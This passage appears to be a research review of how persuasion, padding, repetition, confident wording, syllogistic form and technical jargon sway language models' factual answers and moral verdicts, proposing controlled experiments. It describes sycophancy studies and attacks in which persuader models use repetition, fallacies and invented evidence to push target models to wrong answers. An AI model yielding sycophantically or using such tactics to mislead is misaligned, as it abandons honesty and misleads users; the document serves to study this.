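| Random tokens | 54.7 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The rate rose at every step, by an average of 2 to 4 points each time the length doubled. But 20 tokens of padding had almost no effect, while 20 tokens repeating the conclusion raised the rate by 16 points, as much as padding that was as long as the original reasoning.

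Zhao and colleagues then kept the filler at 362 tokens, the average length of Hunyuan's reasoning, and varied how often the conclusion appeared in it. A single copy gave a persuasion rate of 73 to 74%, and ten copies gave about the same. Placing the copies at the beginning, middle or end hardly mattered. They describe target models as "highly sensitive to repeated high-level claims", but on these figures the first extra statement of the conclusion affected Qwen's persuasion rate, with almost no further effect from the other nine.

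The first version of the paper attributed the persuasive power of reasoning to its logical coherence and not just its length. The revised version added the tests with random tokens, the repeated conclusion and fixed lengths, and says that length and repetition have causal effects of their own. The new tests support that claim for this pair of models on MMLU.

### Is it really persuasion?

Filler could raise the persuasion rate simply by making the target model worse at answering questions. A model that can no longer keep track of the question might copy the only answer in its prompt.

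Very long inputs may do this kind of damage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two models did at least 7.9% worse with 30,000 extra tokens, even though the researchers had masked those tokens so the models couldn't read them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that masking leaves a kind of gap that doesn't occur in training, so length may not have caused the loss. A small Qwen2.5 model's MMLU score fell only from 59.1% to 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary, unmasked filler. The same amount of whitespace cut the score to 36.0%, though half as much had no such effect.

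Zhao and colleagues added at most 1,000 tokens, and ordinary filler does little harm at that scale. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found broadly similar success rates after noise lengthened each item from about 136 tokens to 326. Worse performance on longer input therefore probably doesn't explain the whole 16-point effect of padding, but it could explain part of it, since blanks and random tokens are stranger input than ordinary text. Experimenters could check by putting the same filler before the question, outside the persuader's message. They could also count how often the model switched to B or C, which nobody had argued for.

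*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. A single persuasive paragraph lowered accuracy much more than four rounds of neutral paragraphs of the same length, which left it close to 100%. The neutral paragraphs didn't accompany an argument for any answer, whereas the filler in the MMLU experiment always came with a case for D. Both results make sense if length can strengthen a claim but does little by itself.

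Zhao and colleagues also examined Qwen's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. In one example, each token of the conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the model's final layer, and each token of the explanation received 0.03%. They see this as a sign that the model relies more on confident conclusions than on reasons. But explanations are longer than conclusions, so they could receive as much attention in total. If the conclusion had 15 tokens and the explanation 315, each would receive about 9.5%.

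Hiding the key words of the conclusion stopped the model from adopting the wrong answer, even when the explanation was left in place. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hiding those words can also remove the answer the model would have to adopt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that attention weights are not evidence of causes.

### How far the result extends

Other models may respond less to repetition than Qwen2.5-7B does. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user scrolling through five feeds. One statement appeared in every feed, and the model then rated it on a seven-point scale alongside statements it had not seen. Repetition raised truth ratings by about 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but by only 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5-nano showed no significant change. Qwen's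 ratings of how important the statements were rose even more, by 1.2 points, so it may rate familiar statements higher in general. The study compared five appearances with none, so it can't show whether the later appearances added to the effect.

The target model in the substitution test also could not reason in writing before answering. In their wider comparison on factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that turning on a target model's thinking mode lowered the persuasion rate by about 30 points when the message included the persuader's reasoning and by about 8 points when it didn't. Models that think first might therefore also resist padding better, but nobody has run the substitution test on one.

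Another limitation is that the answers had fixed positions, so some of the movement from A to D may reflect a bias toward one position. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two positions, the pattern of differences between models stayed the same, but the persuasion rates changed.

### More arguments

A longer message should persuade more if the added arguments are good. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding many bad ones. They used 1,919 false versions of known facts, such as the claim that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). A model wrote a message supporting the false claim, and the same model was then the target of that message. They compared eleven persuasion strategies with a plain request. For "argument quantity", the persuader had to give "numerous shallow but detailed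 arguments". For "authority effect", it posed as a respected expert and cited credible-sounding studies or institutions.

| Persuasion rate (%) | No strategy | Many arguments | High-quality arguments | Authority | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 24.1 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 55.3 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 61.5 | 73.1 |
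| GPT-4o (approximate) | 19 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 23 |

(The GPT-4o figures are averages over four subject areas, weighted by the number of claims in each.)

Adding more arguments helped little, if at all. It lowered Llama's rate by 5 points, and the gains of 2 to 3 points for Qwen and Falcon could be due to chance. It worked better than the appeal to authority on Qwen and Falcon, but worse on Llama and GPT-4o. Much as in the social media experiment, repetition had a strong effect on Qwen and little or none on Llama.

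Ju and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two claims put to GPT-4o. The model resisted a long list of arguments that Roth had worked in Paris but accepted the claim when a supposed scholar cited a Paris institute. The list worked better than the scholar for the claim that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists is Thai. Ju and colleagues suggest that citing an authority is more effective for facts about people, and giving many arguments is more effective for general knowledge. Their results for GPT-4o give this little support, because many arguments did not persuade it more often than the plain request in any of the four subject areas.

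The arguments about Thai also show why this is a poor test of whether more reasons persuade. One argument was that Thai script could inspire new designs, which might be a reason to adopt the language but isn't evidence that the society had adopted it. It isn't a test of length either, because the instructions for every strategy asked for a "complete and long paragraph". A low rate could mean that the model was hard to persuade or that it was bad at using the strategy.

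Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, used more relevant arguments. He wrote 30 contested political, historical and religious questions, many about whether something was good or bad, and gave five models three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side. When the arguments came as a plain list before a yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b took that side on 60% of the questions, up from 13% without arguments. Llama 3.3 70B went from 10% to 43%. Arguments written for a different question were generally less effective, so the models were responding at least partly to what the arguments said.

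He found no consistent relation between the number of arguments and their success. However, each question had a fixed number of arguments, from three to seven, so each number was tested on an average of only six questions. Answers to the questions with seven arguments may also have been harder to change than answers to those with three. A better test would give the model three, five and seven arguments on the same question.

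### The missing test on moral disputes

No published study appears to vary only the length of an argument about a moral question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered the wording, viewpoint and persuasion cues in the dilemmas, but they didn't give models longer and shorter arguments for a verdict. The opinion claims in *Reasoning or Rambling?* are closer to moral disputes, but the longer messages may also have had more content. The 16-point effect of padding comes from questions that Qwen could already answer correctly, so it doesn't show how much padding would help the nurse's defender.

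An experimenter could test this by describing the nurse's case to a target model and asking for its verdict several times, to measure how much the verdict varies without any argument. If the model faults her, the experimenter would then give it either the plain defence or one of four versions of about 400 words. The first would add only padding, the second would repeat the conclusion, the third would go into detail about the pay, and the fourth would give further reasons, such as that the colleague had found someone else.

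The description of the case would have to include all of these facts from the start. Otherwise the longer defences would add new information as well as length, and the model might be right to change its answer. Another version would put the padding before the description and keep the defence short. If that produced as many acquittals as padding inside the defence, the extra text would be disrupting the model's judgment, not making the argument more convincing. The experimenter should also test long and short arguments *against* people the model had excused, in case long texts simply make it more lenient.

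One nurse is not enough to detect an effect of padding. If padding had as large an effect as on MMLU, raising the persuasion rate from 46% to 62%, about 150 disputes per version would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 per version.

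## Does confident wording persuade a model more than hedged wording?

Some judge models mark down hedged answers even when the answers are right. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B put more attention on each token of a firm conclusion than on each token of the reasons for it. Researchers test whether a speaker's confidence also changes a target model's answer by keeping the proposed answer fixed and varying how sure the speaker claims to be. A user might say "I am very sure that the answer is X" in one run and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" in another.

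Unlike padding, stated confidence can be weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are right 90% of the time when they say they're very sure and 60% of the time when they say they aren't. Suppose also that each question has two possible answers and that users' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model with no idea of the answer should accept the user's in both cases, but trust the confident one much more. A model that starts out 95% sure of a different answer should keep it either way, because it should still be 68% sure after a confident contradiction and 93% sure after a hedged one. Confident wording should therefore matter most when the model is unsure.

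Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, argue that a statement of certainty adds no evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of one is giving in to social pressure. Such statements do add no evidence in most experiments, because the researchers attach the same confident phrases to right and wrong answers. But a model that sees a single message has no information about this pairing, and outside the experiment a confident phrase might be evidence that an answer is right.

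### Twenty-one phrasings of an opinion

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy or its own assessment. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, studied it using about 42,600 factual questions with answers of a word or short phrase. Fourteen models with freely downloadable weights answered each question with no suggestion from a user, after a user suggested the right answer, and after a user suggested a wrong one.

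Seo and colleagues sorted the 21 phrasings of the suggestion into eight dimensions. One was the user's confidence. The others were the user's expertise, an outside source such as a friend or an article, whether the user presented the opinion as shared ("we think"), who had authority over whom, pressure to be accurate, what was at stake, and whether the user had already submitted an answer.

Seo and colleagues defined four rates, based on whether the model's first answer and the user's suggestion were right, because a single flip rate would mix helpful changes with harmful ones. The averages below cover all models and nine topics.

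| Rate | Model's answer alone | User's suggestion | Model's new answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | right | wrong | wrong | 19.5% |
| Regression rate | right | right | wrong | 4.5% |
| Correction rate | wrong | right | right | 52.8% |
| Self-correction rate | wrong | wrong | right | 9.6% |

Each rate is a share of the cases that began in the same way. For example, the sycophancy rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong after a wrong suggestion, whether or not the new answer was the one the user suggested. Two further measures, correct and incorrect stability, count the answers that didn't change. The regression rate is a useful check on the others because it counts right answers that the model dropped just after the user confirmed them. The model isn't yielding to the user in those cases, so some of the 19.5% is probably also due to disruption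 from the extra text.

Seo and colleagues compared the dimensions by subtracting the model's lowest accuracy under any phrasing in a dimension from its highest. They call this range *manipulativeness*. It was largest for confidence, outside sources and shared opinions. It was at most 0.02 on average for the user's expertise, authority and pressure. A small range means only that the model responded about equally to every phrasing in that dimension, so the user may still have influenced it. The range also tends to grow with the number of phrasings, and there were five for outside sources but only two for confidence.

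Suggestions worded with "I am not very sure" persuaded the models least, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. On the hardest questions, accuracy after a right suggestion was 0.38 with this wording, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 when the user wrote "I think" or "we think" and then asked for the model's own view. Part of the gap may arise because someone who is "not very sure that the answer is X" may be expressing doubt about X, which is arguably a different claim from a tentative suggestion that X is right.

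Confidence made less difference to accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Models might be good at resisting confident errors, but there could also be an effect that accuracy doesn't capture. On a hard question, the model would usually have been wrong anyway, so adopting the user's mistake can barely lower its accuracy. Counting how often the model gave the user's exact answer would show whether "very sure" made it adopt more mistakes.

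The phrasing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. When X was wrong, it lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. The next most harmful phrasing, which cited an expert, lowered it by 0.16. A model that answers X to the "we" question may be reading it literally, because the user has already said what "we" think. The effect was much smaller when the question was "What do you think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" question may change the task.

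Some of the wrong suggestions weren't clearly wrong either. One of the questions on which models changed their answers most often was what sort of creature a water moccasin is. The expected answer was "snake", but Seo and colleagues found that the "incorrect" suggestion on questions like this was sometimes a broader or narrower category that was also correct, such as "reptile" or "viper".

Larger models gave up right answers less often, but they were no better at recovering from their own mistakes after a wrong suggestion. The Qwen models followed users the most overall, but phrasing affected them comparatively little. A model may therefore be easy to persuade even if confident wording has little effect on it.

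### Stated confidence and explanations

*How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) found that stated confidence had only a small effect. One model, the "advocate", recommended each possible answer to a multiple-choice question in turn, and a second model then answered the question. The paper calls the second model the judge, but it is closer to a target model. The paper measures *influence* as how often the second model picks the recommended answer, even if it would have picked that answer alone. With four options, a model that ignored the advocate would still score 25%.

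Influence was high for all three models tested (Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon), and lower on datasets where the models did well unaided. In a preliminary experiment, the prompt stated how confident the advocate was before asking for an answer. The plotted results are for Mixtral, which gave a recommended answer somewhat more probability when the stated confidence was higher. Such a shift need not change the answer, since a model that raises an option's probability from 60% to 70% would pick that option either way.

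Recommendations with a short explanation influenced models less than bare ones. Anagnostidis and Bulian suggest that models may notice bad reasoning when they see it, although explanations for wrong answers still swayed them. A bare "the correct answer is B" also sounds completely certain already, so an explicit statement of confidence may add little.

### Narrators who defend themselves

The main evidence on moral questions comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. They collected about 129,000 verdicts on edited posts and compared each with the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post. As persuasion cues, they added six kinds of sentence, three meant to make the narrator look worse (self-criticism, other people's disapproval, and an admission of having behaved this way before) and three meant to help the narrator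 (a claim of innocence, other people's support, and a complaint that the other party always acts like this). Surface edits changed an irrelevant detail, such as the weather.

| Verdicts that changed (%) | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | New point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 13.4 |
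| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| All models | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 |

The cues probably had more effect than the table suggests. The table puts the flip rate barely above the noise floor overall, and below it for DeepSeek, but the two figures measure different things. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all agree, while a flip is a disagreement between one new verdict and the majority of those three. If a model strays from its usual verdict in 3% of runs, three runs will disagree on almost 9% of posts, but one further run will stray on only 3%. The 10.8% flip rate should therefore probably be compared with a floor of about 3 to 6%.

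Adding a claim of innocence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", raised the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 percentage points, the opposite of the intended effect. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which he feared would make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody before the edit, but three blamed him after it, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

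Chance is unlikely to explain the shift towards blaming the narrator. Across the three cues meant to help the narrator, 1,404 verdicts changed towards blame and 938 changed away from it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reran a sample of the original posts, 15 verdicts changed towards blame and 20 changed away.

A more serious problem is that the editing also removed signs of remorse. In the tea post, the claim of innocence replaced the man's closing question about whether he was in the wrong. The instructions also told Gemini to remove any statement that contradicted the new line, such as "I probably overreacted". In another post, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up." Someone who regrets shouting is usually easier to forgive than someone who doesn't, so the models may have responded to the missing remorse rather than the claim of innocence. The experiment also didn't compare hedged and confident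 versions of the claim, and "I don't think I did anything wrong" is fairly mild. It therefore shows what happens when narrators defend themselves, but not whether a more confident defense makes things worse.

Changing the point of view flipped far more verdicts than any persuasion cue. Retelling the post in the first person without its Reddit language changed 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling it neutrally in the third person changed 27.3%. A neutral retelling removes much of the narrator's tone, including any hedging or self-defence. However, the retold posts also came with different judging instructions and verdict labels, so the changes can't be attributed to point of view alone. On unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, changed 22.5% of verdicts.

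The models also judged the narrator more harshly when asked for a verdict. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, they put the narrator alone at fault 38.2% of the time under the standard prompt, but 9.2% of the time when they received the post with no instructions. They may therefore be less severe with someone who defends themselves in an ordinary chat.

### Confident onlookers

Bhalla and Gligorić used the same kind of Reddit post but added the opinion of a user outside the conflict. After each of 500 posts, the user wrote that the original poster was or was not "the asshole", with "I think maybe", "I think probably" or "I'm certain". The model then had to blame or excuse the poster. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the model blamed posters when the user blamed them to how often it blamed the same posters when the user excused them. The table converts the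 scores back into ratios, so 1.0 would mean that the user's opinion made no difference.

| Ratio of blame | "Maybe" | "Probably" | "Certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

"Probably" had more effect than "maybe" in all six models, which makes sense because "maybe he's at fault" is compatible with "maybe he isn't" and gives the model little information. The step from "probably" to "certain" is a better test of confidence, and it made only Mistral and Gemma follow the user more by a statistically significant amount. Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that sycophancy increases with the user's commitment to a view, but for plain statements about these moral disputes, the evidence supports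 this mainly for the step from "maybe" to "probably".

For the Claude models, the form of the sentence mattered more than how certain it sounded. "Consider that OP is certainly an asshole" (OP is the original poster) and its opposite gave ratios of 2.2 to 3.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for "I'm certain". The models may have taken "consider" as an instruction, which they have more reason to follow than an opinion.

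Telling models not to be sycophantic did not work reliably. On a separate set of debate questions, the instruction made Llama follow the user more. Asking models to work out what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite reduced the effect to near zero in most of them. Claude Sonnet, the only model tested further, still responded to real evidence when asked to do this.

### Testimony or self-defence?

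On factual questions, confident users persuade models more than hesitant users do, but a narrator who claims innocence attracts more blame. One explanation is that the two statements are different kinds of evidence. When a user is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, their confidence suggests that they know. A narrator who denies doing wrong has already told the story, so the denial adds no facts, and the narrator benefits if the model accepts it. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes how people weigh a speaker's motives as well as their reliability, a habit psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Models could have learned something similar from human writing. The results for onlookers fit this explanation, since models moved towards the onlooker's view and an onlooker has no obvious stake.

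But distrust of a self-serving statement only explains why a model would ignore it. If a nurse says she did nothing wrong and the model ignores her opinion, its verdict should not change. Blame would rise only if the model treated the denial as a sign of something bad, such as arrogance or a lack of remorse, or reacted to whatever the edit removed. The studies also used different models and prompts. In the factual study the speaker was the user, while in the other the speaker was the narrator of a post that the model had to judge.

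A direct test would keep the post intact, including any remorse, and change only who makes the statement and how sure they are. The nurse who broke her promise could say "I'm certain I did nothing wrong" or "I think I probably did nothing wrong." Her mother, or a stranger who had read about the case, could say the same of her. If models distrust self-serving claims, the stranger's defence should help the nurse most, and her own and her mother's should help less or even increase blame. If the stranger's confident defence also increased blame, the models would be reacting against confident excuses in general. The nurse could also say "I'm certain I was wrong", which should carry more weight than her denial because it goes against her interest.

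If this explanation is right, motive should also matter for factual questions. A user who says "I'm very sure the answer is X, and I win a bet if it is" should persuade a model less than an equally confident user with nothing to gain.

Another experiment could test whether models treat confidence as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes prompts that state how often a source is right on comparable questions. A researcher could adapt these to say that a user is right 70% of the time, whether sure or unsure. A model that used confidence only as a guide to accuracy would give the user's confident and unsure statements the same weight. If "I am very sure" still persuaded the model more often, the wording would be having an effect without serving as evidence.

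## Do logical form and technical vocabulary make a weak moral argument more convincing?

The syllogistic defence of the nurse presents a weak argument as two premises and a conclusion, so a model might mistake it for a proof. Philosophical vocabulary might also make the argument sound more rigorous than it is.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if at least one premise is false, and an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. If the colleague had already found someone else for the shift, perhaps the nurse did nothing wrong, but that wouldn't make a bad argument about pay sound.

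### Two bad arguments for the nurse

Here is a valid argument with a doubtful premise:

- Premise 1: It is never wrong to take better-paid work.
- Premise 2: The nurse's shift at the other hospital was better-paid work.
- Conclusion: It was not wrong for the nurse to take that shift.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, but the first premise is false. A surgeon who walked out of an operation for a better-paid one would clearly be doing wrong. The defender could weaken the premise to "It is usually not wrong to take better-paid work", which is true, but then the argument is no longer valid, because the nurse's case might be an exception.

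The next argument changes the meaning of a word halfway through, a fallacy called *equivocation*:

- Premise 1: People do nothing wrong when they do what they are free to do.
- Premise 2: The nurse was free to work at the other hospital.
- Conclusion: The nurse did nothing wrong when she worked there.

Suppose that her promise wasn't legally binding. The premises then depend on what "free" means:

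| Meaning of "free" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No law or contract forbids it | False, since lying to a friend is usually legal | True |
| No moral duty forbids it | True | Doubtful, since she had promised her hours |

The argument seems to work only if the reader takes "free" in the moral sense in the first premise and the legal sense in the second. If "free" has the same meaning throughout, whichever meaning that is, the argument is valid but has a false or doubtful premise.

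A model could accept the argument about freedom because it looks like a proof, and miss the change in meaning. It could also recognize that the argument about pay is valid and become more likely to accept its false premise as a result. But a formal layout could also help a model resist, because "It is never wrong to take better-paid work" is easier to challenge on its own line.

### Plausible conclusions and valid arguments

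People often accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, because the argument's content influences a judgment that should depend only on its form. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the same effect in ten Qwen and Gemma models.

The study used 1,280 syllogisms about everyday categories, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. For example, "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion, while "no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid but has a true one. The models had to say, either immediately or after reasoning step by step, whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The table averages the ten models' results on the test set, which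 was 30% of the syllogisms.

| Judged valid (%) | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 63.8 | 92.2 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 20.4 | 7.8 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 7.5 | 3.5 |

In a study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, when models answered immediately, a true conclusion raised their accuracy on valid syllogisms by 34 points and lowered it on invalid ones by 13. The content effect, which the study defines as the average of these two differences, was about 23 points. It fell to about 5 when the models reasoned before answering.

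Looking like a syllogism wasn't enough to make an argument convincing. The models rejected more than 90% of the invalid syllogisms with false conclusions, and they also rejected over a third of the valid ones with false conclusions. A target model that faults the nurse presumably finds "She did nothing wrong" implausible, so it may reject even a valid argument for it. This extrapolates from statements about dogs and cats to a dispute about a promise. The study also presented every argument as premises and a conclusion, so it can't show whether the same argument would persuade less in ordinary prose.

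Stronger models rarely make these mistakes on simple syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each judged at least 99% correctly and accepted almost no invalid ones. Their accuracy was less than 2 percentage points higher when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. Across all 14 models, the average gap was 10.8 points.

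However, that average is a poor measure of the content effect, because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Most invalid syllogisms therefore fell into the group where validity and believability matched. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would show a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points, but it also called 84% of the valid arguments invalid.

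Gemma 3 27B made the opposite error. Its scores imply that it accepted about 45 of the 84 invalid syllogisms, although only 20 had believable conclusions. It may treat anything laid out as a syllogism as a proof, or it may tend to answer "correct" whatever the form of the argument. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it included no arguments in ordinary prose.

### Can valid steps make a premise seem true?

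Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. At each layer of a model, they took the average activations just before it called an argument valid and subtracted the average just before it called one invalid:

*v*<sub>validity</sub> = *μ*<sub>valid</sub> − *μ*<sub>invalid</sub>

They calculated a vector for truth in the same way, using single statements that the model had called true or false. In the two models they describe in most detail, the vectors for validity and truth pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Vectors for two unrelated distinctions, such as that between harmful and harmless requests, had similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity vector.

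The researchers then added the validity vector to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model judged whether a statement was true. In some of the later layers, this reversed a large share of the judgments. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises too. A model that learned this pattern might treat a valid argument as a sign that its premises are true, which would help the nurse's defender. But Bertolazzi and colleagues changed the activations directly and didn't test whether *reading* a valid argument makes a model more confident in its premises.

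### Technical-sounding falsehoods

Judge models sometimes overlook fallacies in the answers they grade, and a fallacy may also change a model's own answer. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called LoFa to measure this second effect. It has 1,952 factual questions, each with a false claim to argue for.

DeepSeek-R1 first invents evidence for the false claim. It is instructed to use "precise, technical-sounding language", distort a piece of truth, and make up statistics and study names. For the false claim that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, for example, it invented a "Granite Analysis Project" that had used "advanced isotopic tracking" to show that silicon made up 55.4% of the crust. The same model then receives the invented evidence along with real facts from Wikipedia, and writes arguments for the claim using each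 of ten fallacies.

The target model must first answer the question correctly and then not be persuaded by the false claim when it is stated without an argument. It then reads up to three arguments that use the same fallacy and answers the question again after each. Shen and colleagues define resistance as the share of these cases in which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after three arguments, and they count "don't know" as resisting. The table gives results from one of the benchmark's four question sets. A *straw man* argument attacks a distorted version of the opposing view.

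| Resistance (%) | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning | Average of all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 57.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.3 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 89.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 39.2 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.2 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 96.7 | 90.4 |

The technical-sounding evidence has no column because it was available for all ten fallacies, so LoFa can't show whether it persuades models more or less than equivocation or a straw man does. Some arguments used more of it than others. The appeals to authority about oxygen cite invented percentages and an "AI-driven analysis", while the hasty generalisations mention granite mountains and the Sahara. Resistance rose by 3 to 12 points on average when GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1, but the arguments changed along with the evidence.

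Invented evidence also gives the target model a false reason, not just technical vocabulary. If silicon really made up 55.4% of the crust, that would settle the question. To test the effect of the vocabulary alone, an experimenter would have to state the same false figure once in everyday words and once in technical ones.

The Llama models were worst at resisting equivocation, and the larger models did little better. Resistance averaged 26% across the four question sets for the smallest model and 29% for the largest, with about fifty times as many parameters. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that Qatar would host the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil was the true host because it supplied the spirit of the event, many of the players and much of the broadcasting. Llama eventually agreed that Brazil was hosting "in a sense", and then picked Brazil as its answer.

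The model may have accepted a new meaning of "host" without forming any false belief about where the matches would take place, though that is still a mistake when the question uses the ordinary meaning. The persuader also announced the new meaning openly, while the argument about the nurse's freedom works only if nobody notices the change in meaning. How a model responds to an open redefinition may not predict whether it would catch a hidden one.

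The resistance scores also mix the effect of the fallacies with the effect of repetition, because each argument in the published conversations ends by repeating the false claim. The model had withstood that claim only once before the arguments began, so some models might have given in to three more repetitions with no argument at all. As with the syllogisms, a prompt to think step by step helped, raising GPT-4's resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 points. The models were already fairly old when Shen and colleagues tested them in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

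### From facts to moral arguments

Shen and colleagues left moral questions out of LoFa because they wanted every change of answer to be a clear error. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the philosophical vocabulary of a moral argument, or only whether its premises are numbered.

The closest evidence comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), which trained a small Gemma model on its own judgments of moral arguments. The model argued 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each from five ethical standpoints, such as Kant's. For every prompt, it wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. If its judgments favored formal-looking philosophy, its arguments should have become more formal during training.

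The results were mixed. Words like "must" and "should" had the strongest link to reward and became much more common. "Thus" also became much more common. But numbered lists became rarer, and when the model had to argue as a Kantian, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000. These declines are only weak evidence that the judge doesn't favour jargon and numbered steps, because training can also spread features that the judge doesn't favour. Bullet points, for example, became more common despite a slightly negative link to reward. The eight arguments also differed in substance, so "must" may have appeared more often in the better ones.

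Rewarding arguments in this way did not improve the model's moral judgment. It became less likely to change its verdict when the order of the options changed, but its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In a separate test on human-written arguments, the small model's overall preferences agreed most often with its ratings of rhetoric, and a larger Gemma model's with its ratings of logic, so presentation may matter more to smaller models.

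The idea that formal language helps a weak moral argument is thus an inference from other kinds of question, and the work on syllogisms gives some reason to doubt it. An experimenter could test it with matched versions of the argument about pay:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | It is never wrong to take better-paid work. The nurse's shift at the other hospital was better-paid work. Therefore, it was not wrong for her to take that shift. |
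| Numbered | Premise 1: It is never wrong to take better-paid work. Premise 2: The nurse's shift at the other hospital was better-paid work. Conclusion: Therefore, it was not wrong for her to take that shift. |
| Technical | The acceptance of more highly remunerated employment is invariably morally permissible. The nurse's shift at the other hospital constituted more highly remunerated employment. Therefore, her acceptance of that shift was morally permissible. |

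A fourth version would combine the technical wording with the numbering. The technical terms must not change the claim. Adding "prima facie" to the first sentence, for example, would turn a rule without exceptions into one that allows them, which is more plausible. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a similar condition for courtroom-style debates, in which a speaker restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms without adding evidence. A separate condition in that paper lengthens the argument without making it more technical. The nurse experiment would need the same control, since technical wording tends to be longer.

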